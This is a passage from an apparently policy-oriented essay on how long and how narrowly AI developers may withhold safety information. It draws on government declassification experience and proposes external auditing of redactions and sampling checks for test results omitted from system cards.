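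More outside readers may soon have access. The companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The announcement does not mention redactions, and an auditor hired by the company may hesitate to complain about them. Reviews could also be slow, as ISCAP's long backlog shows, and a review that takes a year would be almost useless for a model that lasts six months.

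### Expiry dates, narrow lists and audits

Automatic declassification released far more pages than ISCAP did, which is strong evidence for expiry dates. They worked less well when presidents postponed them or agencies insisted on reviewing every page first. A developer's expiry date should therefore take effect unless someone gives a specific reason for an extension. De Mooy wants the same default for the government's reviews of AI models, with release when the time runs out unless officials invoke a defined legal power.

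Developers cannot infer from the government's experience with a 25-year rule how long their own secrets should last. If a company replaces its models every six months, even a two-year limit would release information about a model four generations old. A six-month limit might suit many test results, but prompts that defeat a safeguard should stay secret until the company has fixed it. A short limit would be harder to justify for a training method, which may remain valuable to competitors for years.

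A list of what developers may withhold would help only if its entries were specific. The president's order already limits classification to eight categories, but they are so broad that they exclude little of what a defense or intelligence agency handles. The Energy Department achieved more by reconsidering its secrets topic by topic. For a developer, "working prompts that defeat a current safeguard" would be a useful entry, while "safety-sensitive information" would cover almost anything. The graphite measurements are a good model for an entry, because they were a specific technical result that a rival had got wrong and could have used.

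Trade secrets need the most careful definition. A company could argue that a safeguard's failure rate is commercially valuable because customers would leave if they knew it. The list could protect training methods, customer data and unreleased products, and explicitly exclude all safety test results. Companies would probably resist, and some might respond by running fewer tests. The government record provides no evidence on that risk, because an agency cannot avoid having secrets by not looking for them.

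Redactions would be easier to audit at an AI developer than in government, because one person could read every redacted passage in a report. METR read all five in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Government inspectors mostly checked markings and learned little about whether the secrets were necessary. An auditor of AI developers could make the same mistake by checking that each redaction had a footnote but not whether the passage was dangerous.

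The auditor should also look for test results missing from the system card. He could draw 20 tests at random from the company's internal log and check whether the card mentions each one. If the company had left out 10 percent of its tests, he would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one omission. He would need the original log, because a list the company prepared for the audit could omit the same tests.
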